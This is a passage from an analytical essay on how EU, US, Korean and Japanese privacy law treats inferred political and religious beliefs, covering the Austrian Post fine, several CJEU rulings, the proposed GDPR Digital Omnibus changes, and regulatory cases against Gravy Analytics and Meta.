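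The VwGH upheld the finding of gross negligence, a serious failure to take care. According to one official summary of the judgment, VwGH (2026), the company's data protection manager and data protection officer had worked with the departments concerned to check whether the ratings were lawful. They wrongly concluded that the ratings were not personal data and did not go on to examine whether they were special category data.

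The court held that this check did not clear the company of gross negligence but did count in its favour when setting the fine. The distinction makes sense, because a company that follows a compliance procedure deserves a lower fine than one that never checks. But a company that sells political parties a list of who is likely to favour them has an obvious reason to look at the rules on political opinions, even if its lawyers believe they have found a way around them. Knyrim's article helps the company only a little here, since it appeared after the affair had become public.

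Two other arguments for a smaller fine had little success. The company wanted the court to consider only the revenue connected with the unlawful conduct, but the court used the whole group's annual revenue, as GRC Report notes. The company was also already under a ban, but the court held in VwGH (2026) that it still needed to be deterred from further violations in address trading and direct marketing.

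The €13 million fine comes to about €6 for each of the 2.2 million people the company labelled, and part of it is for misusing parcel data. None of the money goes to those people, who had to sue for compensation themselves.

### What the people with a label could claim

In 2019, the regional court in Feldkirch, in western Austria, awarded a man €800 because Austrian Post had stored party ratings about him without his consent. He was the first person to win money over the ratings, but the higher regional court in Innsbruck overturned the award in 2020, ruling that he had not shown they had done him any real harm.

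Another claimant's case reached the EU court. OBLIN Attorneys at Law's *Preliminary Questions Referred To ECJ* (2021) reports that he used his right of access to ask what the company held about him, and learned that it had presumed he had an affinity with the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ). He found this insulting, shameful and damaging to his reputation. He asked the civil courts to prohibit the company from processing such data about him and to award him €1,000.

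He won the prohibition at every level. In its judgment of April 2021 the Supreme Court held that it made no difference that the company had since deleted the label and had never published it, because the company could create it again. He lost on the money in the first two courts, which thought that his distress fell below the threshold for compensation. The Supreme Court put three questions about this to the EU court, in the case now known as C-300/21:

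- whether a violation of the GDPR is enough for compensation, or the claimant must also have suffered harm;
- whether EU law sets further requirements for how national courts calculate the amount;
- whether the harm must go beyond the annoyance that the violation itself causes.

The EU court ruled on 4 May 2023 that, to receive compensation, a claimant must show that he suffered damage and that the violation caused it. The damage does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness, so a national court may not dismiss real distress as too slight. National law determines the amount, as long as its rules do not make compensation practically impossible to obtain or treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones. Compensation should cover the harm in full, without a further sum as punishment.

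The Court of Justice did not rule on whether party ratings fall under Article 9, because the Austrian court had not asked. It removed one of the reasons for refusing the man his €1,000, but left the Austrian courts to assess his distress and decide whether he should receive the money. The Innsbruck court's reason for overturning the €800 award still partly holds, since a claimant must show some harm.

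Accuracy can therefore affect a claim for damages, even though the ratings were unlawful whether they were right or wrong. A person can be compensated only for the harm a rating caused him. If the company wrongly labelled him a supporter of a party he detests, he may find it easy to explain why he was upset. Someone labelled correctly may worry about who will see the list, but if nobody has seen it, he will have to persuade a court that the worry itself is a harm. The EU court's test allows either claim.

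Most of the 2.2 million people will never sue, because they have to ask for their record before they can object to it, and a few hundred euros is seldom worth a lawsuit. The threshold still mattered to the company. If each person had been entitled to even €100 for the violation alone, the company would have owed €220 million, about 17 times the final fine.

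## The EU Court of Justice on data that reveal beliefs indirectly

The Austrian courts decided that a guessed party preference falls under Article 9 without asking the Court of Justice of the European Union how broadly the article applies. The Court addressed that question in August 2022, in a case about a Lithuanian register of officials' private interests, and in three more judgments by October 2024. It interpreted the article broadly each time. Critics object that this interpretation could make almost any record about a person count as sensitive, and in 2025 the European Commission considered adding a narrower rule to the GDPR.

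### A partner's name in a Lithuanian register

Case C-184/20 arose from a Lithuanian law that required the heads of bodies receiving public funds to declare their private interests to an ethics commission, which published most of the contents online. A declaration named the person's spouse, cohabitee or partner, and listed gifts worth more than €150 and recent transactions worth more than €3,000. The head of one such body filed no declaration and challenged the commission's finding that he had broken the law. The Lithuanian court hearing his challenge referred questions to the EU Court of Justice.

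A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but together with the declarant's name it usually shows whether the couple is of the same sex, so a reader can draw a conclusion about the declarant's sexual orientation. The Court described this inference as "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". It had to decide whether data that reveal someone's orientation only through such an inference are special category data.

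Article 9 prohibits processing data "revealing" a person's origin, political opinions, beliefs or union membership, and data "concerning" their health, sex life or sexual orientation. The Court agreed with its Advocate General, who gives a non-binding opinion before the judges rule, that "revealing" suits data from which a reader has to infer something. "Concerning" seemed to require "a more direct and immediate link". Taken literally, the article would have covered indirect evidence of someone's politics but not of their sexual orientation.

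The Court rejected that result for two reasons. First, the GDPR defines data concerning health as data that "reveal" information about someone's health, so its drafters did not distinguish "concerning" from "reveal". Second, the broader reading fit the purpose of the rules. Special category data get extra protection because processing them can interfere especially seriously with private life, and the Court thought this protection would be ineffective if it excluded indirect disclosure. Publishing data that are "liable to disclose indirectly" a person's sexual orientation therefore counts as processing special category data.

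This argument is stronger for beliefs than for sexual orientation, because Article 9 uses the word "revealing" for religion and politics. The appeal to purpose, though, can't show how far the article extends, because every broader reading gives people more protection. The facts of the case were also fairly easy. Lithuanian names usually indicate a person's sex, so a reader could be almost sure whether a couple was of the same sex. A playlist is much weaker evidence of someone's politics, and the Court did not say how strong the evidence has to be.

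### Wrong guesses and unintended ones

The next case came from Germany. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, the country's competition authority, prohibited Facebook from combining people's accounts with records of their activity on other websites and apps unless they agreed. Many sites carry Facebook's buttons or tracking code, which report visits to the company. A court in Düsseldorf asked the Court of Justice whether such reports are special category data when the site is, for instance, a gay dating service or a political party's homepage.

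In July 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Case C-252/21* that collecting these visits, linking them to an account and using them falls under Article 9 if it "allows information falling within one of those categories to be revealed" (quoted in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*). This applies whether the information is about the user or someone else. The Court left the German judges to determine whether Facebook's data met this test.

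The Court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct. This confirmed what the Austrian Supreme Court had concluded two years earlier about party ratings.

It also doesn't matter whether the controller is trying to obtain sensitive information. The Lithuanian ethics commission had no interest in anyone's sexual orientation, and Facebook could have argued that it was only looking for people likely to click on an advertisement. Software that groups users by what they click can unintentionally sort them by religion. Under this judgment, the company using it can't avoid Article 9 by arguing that it only wanted clicks.

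People also visit websites out of curiosity or for work. A journalist who reads a far-right party's site every day may look like a supporter in Facebook's records. In an opinion quoted in JD Supra's *CJEU Advocate General Issues Opinion*, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos doubted that one can always distinguish a person "merely being interested in certain information" from someone who belongs to the protected group. He also doubted that the distinction matters. It matters even less once the law also protects incorrect information, because the journalist then gets the same protection as the party's voters.

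### One sensitive item in a large dataset

Facebook's records mixed visits to political party websites with visits to shoe shops and weather forecasts. The Court held that when a controller collects such data in bulk and can't separate the items at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies.

Suppose a company stores 1,000 messages between a user and a chatbot. In 999 of them she asks about recipes and spreadsheets, and in one she mentions her prayer group. If the company collects the messages together and can't tell them apart, the strict rules on sensitive data apply to all of them. The company could avoid this by filtering out the message about the prayer group, which language models have made much easier. But a filter has to read every message for signs of religion or politics, and that is itself processing sensitive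 data.

The rule on mixed datasets also makes the breadth of the category more important. Many collections of data contain no explicit statement of belief, but if a weak clue also counts, a large collection will almost certainly contain data in the category.

### What a person has "manifestly made public"

A company that lacks explicit consent may try to rely on the exception for data that the person has manifestly made public. The Court read this exception narrowly in the Facebook case, requiring that the person had intended, explicitly and through a clear affirmative act, to make the data accessible to the general public. Visiting a website does not meet this standard, and clicking a "like" or "share" button meets it only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that show the click to an unlimited number of people.

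Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, tested the exception further in C-446/21. At a public panel discussion in Vienna in 2019, he mentioned that he is gay while criticising how Facebook handled such data. He had not put this on his Facebook profile, but he regularly received advertisements aimed at gay people, based on an analysis of his and his friends' interests. An analysis he commissioned also showed that one could infer his sexual orientation from his list of friends.

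Schrems's case therefore involved both a public statement and inferences that Facebook could draw without it. Advocate General Rantos (2024) accepted in his Opinion that Schrems might have made his orientation manifestly public on the panel, but advised that this alone did not allow Facebook to use it for personalised advertising. In October 2024 the Court reached a similar result in a slightly different way, holding that his statement did not entitle Facebook to process other data about his sexual orientation, such as data from outside websites and apps, to analyse them and show him advertisements.

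This largely answers whether public posts can justify an inferred party label. If someone who openly states a fact about himself has not thereby made other evidence of that fact public, someone who posts about Taylor Swift has hardly made public a conclusion about her vote. A company might still argue that it used only the public statement itself, and the Court did not settle how far it may go in that case.

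The judgment also limits profiles that fall outside Article 9. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation allows a controller to process only the data it needs for its purpose. The Court held that a social network may not combine and analyse everything it has obtained about a person for targeted advertising without a time limit or a distinction between types of data. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-446/21, Schrems/Meta* describes this as a tightening of the requirements for personalised advertising. The limit could help people whose profiles contain only values or tastes, because it applies whether or not those count as beliefs.

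### When a probable conclusion is enough

On the same day, the Court decided C-21/23, known as *Lindenapotheke* after the German pharmacy involved. The pharmacy used Amazon to sell non-prescription medicines that only pharmacies may sell. Customers gave their name, delivery address and details of the medicine when ordering. A competing pharmacist sued, arguing that the seller was processing health data without the customers' explicit consent.

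The Court held that an order for medicine is health data even if it is only probable, and not certain, that the medicine is for the person who ordered it. If it is for someone else, the order may reveal something about that person, for instance because the parcel goes to her address. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar had advised that such orders are not health data, because the conclusions one can draw from them are too uncertain. An order for hay fever tablets, for example, doesn't prove that the customer has hay fever, since he may be buying them for his daughter or in case he needs them later.

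The case concerned health, but the Court used the same reasoning about deduction as in the Lithuanian case, so Article 9 probably also covers a bookshop's record of an order for a Koran. Many buyers will be Muslims, though some may be students of religion. The judgment also weakens the obvious defence for anyone who compiles inferred profiles, that a merely probable inference reveals nothing.

However, it sets no minimum probability. In the example with 1,000 people in the first section, a label raised the chance that someone held a belief from 10% to 47%. A single song on a playlist might raise it from 10% to 11%. Both are statistical evidence, but the judges probably did not mean to include the song. One way to exclude it is the Austrian administrative court's test of whether an average outsider would recognise the indication. But this test becomes less useful when a language model can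 detect patterns that an average outsider would miss.

### The objection that the category has no limit

Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, a commentary on the Lithuanian ruling, called the Court's interpretation very broad and predicted a significant impact on organisations that process personal data. The legal scholar Daniel Solove raises a more fundamental objection in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), arguing that the distinction between sensitive and ordinary data has become unworkable because modern inference can derive sensitive data from so much ordinary data.

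Research on inference gives this objection some support, since even Facebook likes can indicate someone's party or religion. The category also grows as software improves, so a controller would have to keep checking old records against new models to know which rules apply.

If courts followed the broad reading consistently, the consequences would be strange. Article 9 has no exception for performing an ordinary contract, so the bookshop would need explicit consent to record what to deliver and to whom. Shops, libraries and streaming services would have to ask for similar consent. People who already click through consent requests without reading them would get many more, and would have even less reason to read the few that matter. Data protection authorities can't pursue every bookshop, so they would have to choose whom to investigate with little guidance from the law.

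These problems are serious, but they mostly concern raw data such as orders, clicks and playlists, and matter much less for inferred profiles. Once a company has written "probably religious" in someone's file, nobody needs to ask what could be deduced from the file, because the company has already recorded the deduction. A court could set a demanding standard for raw data and still treat every recorded guess about religion or politics as special category data. The Austrian courts did roughly this when they ruled on the party ratings and left open the status of the ages and addresses used to produce them.

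In *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), Severin Engelmann and Helen Nissenbaum question the objection's premise that AI can infer everything from everything. They use "privacy nihilism" for the position that the law should therefore give up categories of data. In their view, this position greatly overestimates AI. Developers often force a complicated trait to fit whatever data they have, which they call "conceptual overfitting". For example, a model that identifies "religious" people from the church pages they follow may only have learned who follows church pages.

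The reply is a useful warning against taking a vendor's word for what its model detects. It is now a weaker general defence of the categories, because language models can infer many attributes from ordinary text. It also does little to limit the Court's rule, because a poor model's labels still end up in people's files and are protected even if they are wrong. Engelmann and Nissenbaum themselves don't want the law to rely on the type of data alone. They favour Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which it also matters who passes information to whom and how the recipient uses it.

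### Purpose, context or risk of harm

Under a purpose-based alternative to the Court's test, data would fall under Article 9 only if the controller wanted to learn or use a protected trait. The British regulator relies partly on this idea when it says that anyone who sets out to infer political opinions must comply with the article. Paul Quinn and Gianclaudio Malgieri, in *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data* (2021), favour a test based mainly on purpose, with context as a backstop. The bookshop could then record its orders without special consent, but a data broker would need that consent to search them for Muslims.

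The purpose test is easy to apply to a campaign that orders a list of likely conservatives, but much harder to apply to an advertising system that learns for itself whom to show an advertisement for a gay event, because the company can truthfully say that it never asked for anyone's sexual orientation. The purpose can also change after the data are collected, and anyone who steals the data will have their own purpose for them. The Court has ruled out intention as a condition, so only new legislation could make the purpose test the general rule in the EU.

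In its 2021 guidelines on targeting social media users, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took the view that location data showing one or a few visits to a place of worship would generally not be special category data by themselves. They could become so in combination with other data, or because of the context or purpose of their use. Considering context allows more flexibility and is close to how people judge such matters in everyday life, but it makes the law less predictable, because the same entry may be ordinary in one database and sensitive in another.

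Solove would base protection on harm and risk instead. Legal duties would depend on what someone does or might do with the data, and would be stricter where the danger is greater. This test could protect people against damaging uses of data that are not on any list of sensitive data, such as a score for gullibility. But someone has to predict the harm, and the first to do so will usually be the controller, who has an interest in finding the risk low. Austrian Post's own assessment had concluded that its party ratings posed no high risk.

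The table applies the four tests to three situations. Only the Court's answer on partners' names comes from a judgment; the other entries show how each test would apply.

| Situation | The Court's test | Purpose | Context | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bookshop records an order for a Koran in order to deliver it | Probably covered | Not covered | Usually not covered | Usually not covered |
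| The bookshop uses its orders to sell a list of likely Muslims | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An authority publishes the names of officials' partners | Covered | Not covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |

The tests give the same result for the list of likely Muslims, which is an inferred profile, but different results for the raw data. The purpose test gives the least satisfactory result for the Lithuanian register, because the partners' names could expose people to the same hostility whatever the authority's purpose. Context seems the best guide for raw data despite being less predictable, but there is no need to examine it when the data are a recorded guess about someone's beliefs.

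### The attempt to narrow Article 9

The Commission drafted a much narrower rule but did not propose it. A draft of its Digital Omnibus that leaked in early November 2025 would have limited Article 9, for most categories, to data that directly reveal a protected trait. This would have reversed the result in the Lithuanian case, where readers had to deduce the trait from a name.

The effect on inferred profiles would have been less clear. An entry such as "probably votes for the FPÖ" names the party, so it arguably reveals a political opinion directly. A company could reply that the entry only records a deduction from other data. The word "directly" might have led to years of litigation, but the Commission dropped it from the proposal published on 19 November 2025.

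The exception for AI remained, as did one for checking people's identity with biometric data. The AI exception responds to a real difficulty with mixed datasets. A developer who trains a model on billions of web pages will pick up statements about people's religion and politics however carefully it filters the pages, and under the Facebook judgment a single such statement can bring a whole dataset under the prohibition.

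The EU's data protection authorities did not reject the exception outright. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* lists among the responses to the proposal a call to clarify how much "incidental or residual" processing the exception would allow. The presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, took up this wording in a note that proposed limiting the exception to incidental and residual processing of sensitive data in the development and operation of AI.

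Digital rights groups wanted fewer changes to the GDPR. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of such groups, welcomed the Council's decision to drop several amendments, including the new definition of personal data. Denmark thought the member states were cutting too much. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), it complained in June that the changes to the AI exception and the removal of a separate article on AI left hardly any simplification in this area.

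For people who use chatbots, the most important proposal may have come from Cyprus, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2026. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the Cypriot draft excluded data collected through "prompts" from the exception, at least in the development of AI. A developer could then have relied on the exception for a stray remark about religion on a web page, but not for one that a user had typed into its chatbot. This makes sense because the developer chooses to keep its users' messages and can ask them for consent.

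The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. In *Daten-Omnibus*, Cornelißen (2026) explains that sensitive data may be in training data only incidentally and as a residue, so a developer may not collect them on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete them. If this is technically impossible, it must prevent them from appearing in the model's output or reaching third parties. Cornelißen's summary does not mention the exclusion for prompts. Neither Cornelißen nor White reports any change to the list of protected categories or to the word "revealing".

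The exception would therefore be of little use to a company that keeps inferred profiles. Even if a chatbot wrote "probably religious" in its notes without being asked, the company could delete the note, so it could not rely on the fallback for data that are impossible to remove. The patterns a model learns from its training data, such as which words tend to go with which party, are different because they need not be data about any particular person. But when the model applies them to a named user, the result is new personal data, and Article 9 applies to it.

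A more controversial part of the Council's position is the article on AI that Denmark had missed in June, which returned under a new number. It would let companies rely on their "legitimate interest" to process personal data for developing or operating AI without asking for consent, though people could still object. Two weeks before the agreement, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real personal data, and that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia complained that the GDPR had until then avoided rules for particular technologies.

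The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, called the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It warned in *AI* (2026) that AI companies could use personal data from past decades with virtually no restrictions. The warning is overstated for data about beliefs, because legitimate interest does not lift the prohibition in Article 9. But the plan would make the dispute over the article's limits matter more, since an AI company could often use data outside those limits without asking anyone.

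Cornelißen describes a new rule on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the person's name. Under this rule, such data would not count as personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people behind the codes. The GDPR, including Article 9, might then not apply to a researcher or advertiser who bought coded belief scores. The scores would become personal data again if the buyer passed them to someone who could identify the people.

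Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany had wanted an assessment of how the new cookie rules would affect business and had earlier proposed exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR, so the three votes were not necessarily a defence of stricter privacy rules.

A joint draft report from the European Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees, published on 25 June 2026, largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights and for automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But the two members in charge disagree about the direction. Ströbele Romero reports that Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, has ruled out compromises on data protection, while Aura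 Salla of the centre-right European People's Party wants "a real deregulation agenda". They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and can begin negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission only after that.

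## California, Colorado and South Korea: inferred beliefs outside the EU

The United States has no general federal privacy law, only statutes for particular fields such as medical records, hiring reports and insurance data, so most American rules on inferred beliefs come from the states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). California and Colorado have rules that explicitly mention inferences, whereas the EU Court of Justice had to interpret the word "revealing" to decide whether Article 9 of the GDPR covers them. Neither state counts political opinions as sensitive data, so party ratings like those Austrian Post sold would get less protection there than an inference about someone's religion. South Korea's regulator has fined Meta for inferring both political opinions and religion.

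### California's right to see an inference

The California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in January 2020, lets Californians ask a business for the specific pieces of personal information it has collected about them. The act's definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws "to create a profile about a consumer" reflecting, among other things, the person's preferences, psychological trends, predispositions and attitudes. A profile of someone's values fits this definition whether or not a high score for tradition counts as a religious or philosophical belief.

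Kevin Kiley, a state assembly member, asked Attorney General Rob Bonta whether this right covers inferences that a business has made itself. Bonta and Lee (2022) answered in *Opinion No. 20-303* that it does if the inference meets two conditions.

The first condition is that the business drew the inference from information on the act's list, which includes names, purchases, browsing history, location, religion and even other inferences. The list covers almost anything, whether the business got it from the customer, a data broker or a public register. A business that guesses someone's politics from property records must disclose the guess but need not hand over the records.

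The second condition is that the business uses the inference to create a profile, which Bonta and Lee take to mean predicting a salient characteristic of the person. In their example, a shop works out a customer's nine-digit zip code from her address to deliver a parcel, then deletes the code. The shop does not have to disclose the zip code. If the shop kept the code and used it to guess her income, it would have to disclose the guess.

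Kiley's letter suggested the counterargument that the act covers only information a business has "collected", and a business does not collect what it has made itself. Bonta and Lee replied that the act gives people a right to information collected *about* them, not only *from* them. This reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "collected", but it suits the purpose of the act. The legislature's analysis of the bill referred to Cambridge Analytica, which had used Facebook data to infer people's party and voting behaviour. If those people had asked for their data and received only a list of pages they had liked, they would not have learned what the company had inferred about them.

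The distinction between "about" and "from" may hurt consumers who want an inference deleted. Bonta and Lee describe the right to deletion as covering information that a business collects *from* people. A business could argue that it must show a woman its note that she is "probably religious" but need not delete it, because the note did not come from her. The opinion does not address this argument.

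### What trade secrecy still protects

Businesses had warned that disclosing inferences could reveal their trade secrets. Bonta and Lee distinguish between the algorithm, which may be a trade secret, and its result for one person. A company must tell someone that it has labelled him a "likely voter", but it does not have to explain how its software weighed his purchases and social media posts.

An inference could itself be a trade secret if it has economic value because competitors do not know it and the company makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The company has to prove this, and it can't refuse a request just by calling the information "proprietary". The issue came up repeatedly while the attorney general's office was writing its regulations, but nobody gave the office a concrete example of an inference that was a trade secret.

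Businesses have some reason to worry that a competitor could recruit thousands of people to request their profiles, then use the answers to reconstruct a company's model. California law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to obtain a trade secret, so the company might have no claim against the competitor. But a risk that depends on so many volunteers is a weak reason for refusing to tell one person what is in her own file.

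The opinion does not bind the courts, although they usually give such opinions weight. The act does not apply to public authorities, nonprofit organisations or most small businesses, so a nonprofit campaign group can list people as likely supporters without having to tell them. People can sue under the act only over certain data breaches and otherwise depend on the state to enforce it.

The California Consumer Privacy Act does not require a business to ask permission before it builds a profile of someone. People can see their profiles and forbid their sale, but they have to know which businesses to ask. In 2020, voters approved a ballot measure that added stronger rules for "sensitive personal information", which includes religious or philosophical beliefs and union membership but not political opinions. Later additions to the list, such as citizenship status and neural data, did not include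 political opinions either.

Even for sensitive information, Californians have only a right to tell a business to limit its use. That right applies only if the business processes the information for the purpose of inferring characteristics about the person. California therefore uses a version of the purpose test that the EU Court of Justice ruled out. For example, a bookshop could record a customer's order for a Koran so that it can deliver the book, but she could object if the shop used the order to work out her religion.

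### Colorado's rule on sensitive data inferences

Colorado requires consent in advance. Its Privacy Act protects personal data "revealing" certain traits, the same word that caused so much argument in Europe. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Regulations*, in force since July 2023, settle the argument in a definition: "revealing" includes "sensitive data inferences". These are inferences that a controller makes from personal data, alone or in combination with other data, and uses to indicate a person's:

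- race or ethnic background;
- religious beliefs;
- physical or mental health, including any diagnosis;
- sexual orientation or sex life;
- citizenship status.

In the regulations' example, location data become sensitive when a company uses them to infer that a person visited a mosque and to infer her religious beliefs. They are not necessarily sensitive just because someone could deduce her religion from them. The definition does not require the inference to be correct or even probable. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the 90 the classifier labelled wrongly would have the same protection as the 80 it labelled correctly.

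The consent requirement has one exception for inferences. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Duty Regarding Sensitive Data*, a controller may go without consent for people over 13 if it meets four conditions:

- The purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer from the context.
- The controller permanently deletes the inference within 24 hours of collecting it or as soon as the processing is complete, whichever comes first.
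- It does not transfer, sell or share the inference with anyone else, including companies that process data on its behalf.
- It uses the data and the inference only for the purpose it has disclosed to the consumer.

The controller must also describe the inferences and the deletion schedule in its privacy notice, and document how it verifies the deletion.

Suppose a recipe website infers that a visitor reading about Passover is probably Jewish, and shows her kosher dishes for the rest of the visit. The website may not need her consent if it then deletes the inference, but it does if it keeps the label "probably Jewish" for her next visit. This exception to the consent requirement also bans sharing the inference, and storing it with an outside cloud provider would probably break that ban. The exception suits brief personalisation by a company that does its own computing, but is of little use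 for a lasting profile such as a chatbot's stored notes about its user.

People in Colorado can also see inferences and marketing profiles about themselves. Companies must provide these even if they contain trade secrets, though trade secrecy may affect the format. The state's correction rules unusually favour people with inferred labels. If a company did not get the data directly from the person and has no documents to support the data, the person's statement that the data are wrong is enough. Otherwise, the company may refuse a correction only if it determines that the data are "more likely than not accurate".

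This standard makes the rarity of a belief legally relevant. Only 47% of the labels in the earlier example were right, so the company could not refuse a correction based on the label alone. If half the group had held the belief, 89% of the labels would have been right, and the company might claim that the statistics supported its guess over the person's own account of her religion. The standard makes more sense for an address or a date of birth, which can be checked against a document.

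### Political opinions are missing from Colorado's list

Baker Donelson's *Consumer Data Privacy Law Guide Colorado* lists the same categories as the regulations, and religious beliefs are the only beliefs among them. Colorado thus leaves out political opinions, as well as the philosophical beliefs and union membership that California includes. The omission covers stated beliefs as well as inferred ones, so a Coloradan who tells a shop that she is a Republican has no more protection than one whose party the shop has guessed. Both can still see and correct the record, because it is ordinary personal data.

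Colorado has amended its privacy rules several times since, without adding political opinions to the categories of sensitive data. The most relevant amendment is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-276* (2025), a law mainly about immigration enforcement. It made location data sensitive if they place a person's device within a radius of 1,850 feet (about 560 metres), and it expressly prohibited selling sensitive data without consent. The mosque example in the regulations is therefore mostly redundant, because precise location data now require consent whether or not anyone draws a conclusion from them.

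The Colorado Department of Law's *Version 2 of Proposed Draft Amendments to the CPA Rules* (2025) mostly concerned children and teenagers, and kept inferences in the definition of "revealing". Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* describes new rules on biometric data and on profiling minors. A 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions lets people ask for inaccurate data to be corrected and for a human to reconsider an adverse outcome, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*. The law could help someone who lost an opportunity because of a wrong political label, but it would not stop a company from creating the label.

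Colorado now protects some evidence of a person's political views better than it protects inferences about those views. A phone record that places her at a party rally is sensitive data, but the label "likely Republican" is not if a company inferred it from her purchases. The Austrian courts, by contrast, protected the party ratings but not necessarily the data behind them.

One likely reason for the omission is that party registration is a public record in many American states, and campaigns have long relied on it. Requiring consent to hold public information would achieve little, and limits on political data also invite free speech objections. But many voters register without a party, so campaigns and data brokers have to guess their politics.

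### The FTC's case against Gravy Analytics

Federal law offers some protection against inferences about politics, though less predictably. In December 2024 the FTC announced a case against Gravy Analytics, a broker of mobile phone location data, and its subsidiary Venntel. In its complaint, the FTC quoted a line from Gravy's marketing material for customers, "Where we go is who we are". The company drew virtual boundaries around places such as churches and clinics, identified phones that had been inside them, and sold lists of the people who carried those phones.

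In the Cambridge Analytica case, the FTC had relied on a broken promise to quiz takers. This time it alleged unfairness, which does not require a promise. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, summarises the three counts:

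- The companies sold precise location data that revealed visits to places of worship, medical facilities and political gatherings.
- They did not take reasonable steps to check that people had consented to the collection of the data.
- They created and sold "audience segments" based on people's religious beliefs, political leanings and medical conditions.

The last of these counts goes furthest, because it treats selling an inferred belief as an injury separate from selling the location data. It also covers political leanings, which neither California nor Colorado classifies as sensitive. Bedoya, another commissioner, agreed that the alleged practices met the threshold for substantial injury.

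Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, dissented on that count. In his view, the FTC Act can require consent to collect and sell location data, but does not limit what someone concludes from lawfully obtained data. His objection raises a difficulty, since nearly every marketing firm sorts people into groups and the act does not list forbidden ones. But the count concerned selling the groups, not just analysing data. A person who agrees to share her location with a weather app can hardly foresee that a stranger will buy her name on a list of churchgoers.

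Gravy and Venntel settled, so no court decided the case. The final order, which the FTC (2025) announced in January, prohibits them from selling, disclosing or using sensitive location data, including data about visits to health-related locations and places of worship. There is a limited exception for national security and law enforcement. The companies must also set up a programme to identify sensitive locations, as the FTC had proposed in December. The order imposes no fine and binds only these two companies. For a broker that infers religion from shopping records, the complaint's reasoning would matter more than the order's terms.

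### South Korea's fine on Meta

South Korea has gone further than any American authority in penalising inferences about belief. On 5 November 2024 its Personal Information Protection Commission announced a fine of 21.6 billion won (about $15.6 million) against Meta. According to ABC News' *S. Korea fines Meta $15M for illegally collecting information on Facebook users*, the commission found after a four-year investigation that Meta had unlawfully collected sensitive information about roughly 980,000 Facebook users between July 2018 and March 2022. The information included their religion, political views and whether they were in same-sex unions.

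Some of the data came from users' own profiles, but Meta inferred much of it from the pages they liked and the advertisements they clicked. It then sorted users by "advertising topics" such as particular religions, transgender issues or North Korean defectors. About 4,000 advertisers used the topics. The method resembles Cambridge Analytica's use of likes, except that Meta ran the platform and so did not need to obtain the data by deception.

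South Korean law treats "thoughts, beliefs, political views, sexual life, etc." as sensitive information, according to the commission quoted in The Record's *South Korean authorities fine Meta $15.6 million for sharing user data*. A company may process such information only in exceptional cases, mainly with the person's separate consent. Meta had mentioned such processing only vaguely in its data policy, which the commission considered insufficient. A general "I agree" at sign-up would therefore not have been enough.

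The commission's decision puts more weight on how advertisers use Meta's topics than on whether Meta had described each person correctly. An advertiser who chooses a religious topic is usually looking for believers and will treat the people in it as believers, even if, as Meta could have argued, the topic records interests rather than beliefs. That argument would be stronger here than in the Austrian case, where the ratings referred to named parties.

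The fine was about $16 per affected user, compared with about €6 in the Austrian Post case. The comparison is rough because both fines also covered other violations. DataGuidance reports that the commission found breaches of three articles of South Korea's privacy act, on sensitive information, security and people's access to their own data. Meta had left unused account recovery pages online, and hackers used them to obtain the personal data of ten users. The company had also denied some users access to the information it held about them.

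Meta had stopped collecting the sensitive information and erased the advertising profiles during the investigation. It said it was confident its products complied with the law. In November 2024 it had not yet decided whether to go to court, according to Asia Business Daily's *Meta "Undecided on Sensitive Information Fine Appeal Lawsuit*. In January 2025 the Seoul Administrative Court upheld the commission's earlier sanctions against Google and Meta for collecting behavioural data without consent, according to *The PIPC Wins Lawsuits against Google and Meta* (2025) from South Korea's Ministry of Justice. Those sanctions concerned the tracking of people across other websites and apps, not inferences about belief, but they also depended on whether users had properly consented.

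### Clues and deliberate guesses in Japan and the UK

Japan's privacy act requires a business to obtain consent before acquiring information about a person's creed. The regulator's guidelines define creed broadly, as a person's basic way of seeing and thinking about things, which includes both thought and faith. This definition could cover many of the values that Article 9 of the GDPR does not mention. However, the guidelines exclude information that merely allows someone to guess at a creed, such as records of buying or borrowing books about religion.

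An order for a Koran is not sensitive in Japan, although it probably is in the EU. The law is less clear once a bookshop uses the order to write "probably Muslim" in a customer's file. The shop could argue that the label is only a guess, and that it acquired nothing from anyone because its own software produced the label. The customer could reply that a record naming her religion is about her creed, whoever wrote it. If the shop is right, businesses have a reason to infer people's beliefs instead of asking about them, because they need consent only if they ask.

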